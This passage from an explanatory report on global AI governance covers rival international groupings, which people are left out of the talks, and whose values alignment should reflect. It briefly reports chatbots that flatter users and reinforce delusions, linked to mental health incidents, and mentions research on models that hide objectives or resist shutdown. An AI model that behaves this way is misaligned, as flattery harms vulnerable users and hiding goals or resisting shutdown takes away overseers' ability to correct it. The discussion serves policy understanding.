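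Whether China will deliver is less certain. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues noted that the founding members were mostly large emerging economies, with few from Africa and none from the West. Some thought the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments. In their view, China has so far helped other countries mainly by publishing models that anyone can download. A university in Dakar benefits because it can run such a model without asking permission, but it also becomes responsible for any safeguards the developer left out.

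The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and other materials for AI. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. Many wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, after the US government delayed the release of one from Anthropic. Both powers are therefore using access to technology to attract partners.

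| Group | Size | United States | China | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 3 governments, with companies and charities | No | No | Funding alignment research |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No | Asking for oversight of frontier AI |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Yes | No | Securing supplies for AI |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries | No | Yes | Helping members develop AI |
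| UN Global Dialogue | 163 delegations in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Discussion |

Of these groups, only the UN's includes both leading AI powers, and it asks the least of its members.

### People without a delegation

A country can take part in talks without its people being represented. Its government may, for example, want AI for surveillance and send a delegate who never mentions it. The Dialogue admitted civil-society groups, but only delegates who had passed a review could attend, according to *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* by the G20 Interfaith Forum, a network of religious organisations. Other groups met separately, and Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a session straight afterwards with many participants from the Global Majority.

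Of the groups left out, children have had the most attention paid to their interests in these discussions, although they can't vote or attend. UNICEF told the Dialogue that children take up AI three times as fast as adults and that the harms are worse for those who don't speak English, according to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026). Speakers wanted independent testing and standards as strict as those for medicines. The co-chairs included children in their summary, and the G7 leaders had already called for chatbots suited to a user's age.

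Children's advocates had advantages that other groups lack. UNICEF is part of the UN, so it didn't need to seek an invitation, and few governments want to argue against protecting children. A union asking for a veto over AI in the workplace would have met much more resistance.

Some workers help make AI safer without having any say in it. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect it. Several said the work had traumatised them. They knew more than most diplomats about what it takes to make a chatbot safe, but policymakers heard from them mainly through journalists.

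In the United States, trade unions and religious leaders have backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March 2026. It calls for people to stay in charge of AI, for companies to be legally accountable, and for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it would be safe and public support for it. The signatories include former advisers to presidents of both parties, such as Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

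However, the declaration doesn't show that ordinary people organised themselves. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, helped organise it, and the institute's largest donation came from Vitalik Buterin. The signatories may still be sincere. A pastor, for example, may have worried about chatbots for years and been glad that someone else paid for the meeting. But the organisers of such a campaign usually write the first draft, and a coalition started by teachers or warehouse workers might have put schools or wages ahead of superintelligence.

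Speakers of poorly served languages depend more directly on outside money. The Gates Foundation has given $2.2 million to African Next Voices, in which researchers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages. Developers can use the recordings to build systems that understand those languages. Vukosi Marivate, who leads the South African part, also sits on the UN's scientific panel.

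Better language data helps people use AI and gives safety researchers more material to study, but it doesn't give speakers a say in what the systems should refuse to do. The foundation's money also comes largely from the fortune Bill Gates made at Microsoft, a company that sells AI. Publishing the data openly reduces this possible conflict of interest, because Microsoft's competitors can use it too.

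One way to judge whether an organisation speaks for a group is to ask whether the group could remove it or its leaders. Union members can vote out a leader who misrepresents them, but villagers whose language a foundation chose to record can't vote out its trustees, and children can't replace UNICEF. Organisations like the foundation and UNICEF may still represent people well, but those people have little power to correct them.

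### Whether everyone needs to be in the room

One argument for inclusion is legitimacy. If a few companies and governments impose a risk on everyone, the others have a claim to be heard even if they have no technical knowledge to offer. This argument is strongest for decisions about how much risk to accept, and weaker for decisions about which mathematical approach to fund, where a vote among 193 governments would add little.

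Excluded people may also know about harms that developers miss. For instance, the African Union's AI strategy treats environmental damage as one of the main risks, including electronic waste and the threat data centres pose to water supplies. Okolo and Raji connect this to Africa's experience of pollution by foreign mining and oil companies. A committee in San Francisco could easily overlook the problem, but it could learn about it from the strategy.

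*Governing AI for Humanity* also argues, on practical grounds, that no state or group of states will be able to control AI as it spreads. A company that dislikes one country's rules could move its computers to another. Moving is hard while frontier AI needs enormous data centres and scarce chips, but it will become easier if powerful models get cheaper to build and run.

Adding countries to a safety agreement only helps if they can enforce it. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* describes a 2026 index of 135 countries, many of which had AI policies but lacked the institutions and tools to enforce them. A worldwide agreement would therefore depend partly on the capacity that developing countries asked for in Geneva.

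Supporters of a small group can reply that very few countries build frontier AI. The UN panel finds that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. If those two governments agreed on strict safeguards and enforced them, they would address most of the danger, even without the agreement of the other 191 governments.

The speed of AI progress also favours a small group. Governments promised the Global Dialogue in September 2024, held it in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, AI systems will be able to complete tasks about three to six times as long at the 2027 meeting as at the 2026 one.

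These are good reasons for a small group that includes the United States and China, but much weaker ones for a group without them, such as the Alignment Project's three governments. Those three can fund research on their own, but the argument from speed doesn't give them a special right to decide how the rest of the world should use the results.

A forum's ideal size also depends on its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* drew its advisers from a limited group of countries and organisations. The UN's panel was open to candidates from everywhere, yet participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought its report and the *International AI Safety Report* largely agreed about the risks. Wider membership doesn't seem to have weakened the science, but it causes more trouble when governments have to accept obligations.

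A few capable countries could sensibly negotiate safeguards quickly, then open the agreement to others and pay for poorer members to take part. The Montreal Protocol grew in roughly this way. However, the founders might write rules that suit themselves and never reopen them. Latecomers would have more protection if the agreement set a date for revising the rules and gave them a vote on the changes.

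### Present harms and whose values count

Some critics object to the emphasis on alignment itself, regardless of who takes part. In *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the social scientist Alondra Nelson argued that technical experts should not decide alone which risks matter or which values AI should follow. They wanted researchers to study the people and institutions around AI as well as the technology, because a system that looks safe in a laboratory can still do harm in a badly run welfare office.

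Some people worry that attention to future AI catastrophes crowds out concern for harms that people already suffer. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

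The experiments are reassuring about public concern but less informative about institutions, which have fixed budgets and limited staff. Britain dropped bias as a focus of its AI Safety Institute when it renamed the institute, but the new focus was mostly on misuse, so it would be unfair to blame alignment research for the change.

Alignment researchers can also answer that present and future harms are often hard to separate. The UN panel links flattering, overly agreeable chatbots to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. A chatbot that reinforces a user's delusion because people tend to rate agreement highly is already misaligned. Methods that fix this might also help with more capable systems, though nobody knows whether they would be enough.

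Whose values count is a harder question. Some researchers say it can wait, because a system that nobody can steer won't follow anyone's values. Waiting is reasonable for research on whether models hide their objectives or resist shutdown, since nearly everyone would want the results.

When an alignment method learns from people's judgements, the choice of people affects what the model learns. Suppose a company trains a model on ratings from 900 Americans and 100 Nigerians, and the two groups disagree about how much adult children owe their parents. A model trained to maximise the average rating will learn the American answer and give it to users in Lagos. This results from whom the company recruited, even though no engineer decided that the American view was better.

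In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that the aim should be to find fair principles that people can accept while continuing to disagree about morality, rather than to find the one true moral theory and build it into machines. This moves the problem from ethics to politics, where societies have some experience of settling disagreements. It also makes exclusion more serious, because a principle can hardly be fair to people who had no part in choosing it.

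In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The model performed about as well as one trained on the company's rules and showed less bias in tests. The exercise shows that a company can let outsiders choose some of a model's values without making the model worse. But all the participants were American, and Anthropic still decided how to turn their votes into training instructions.
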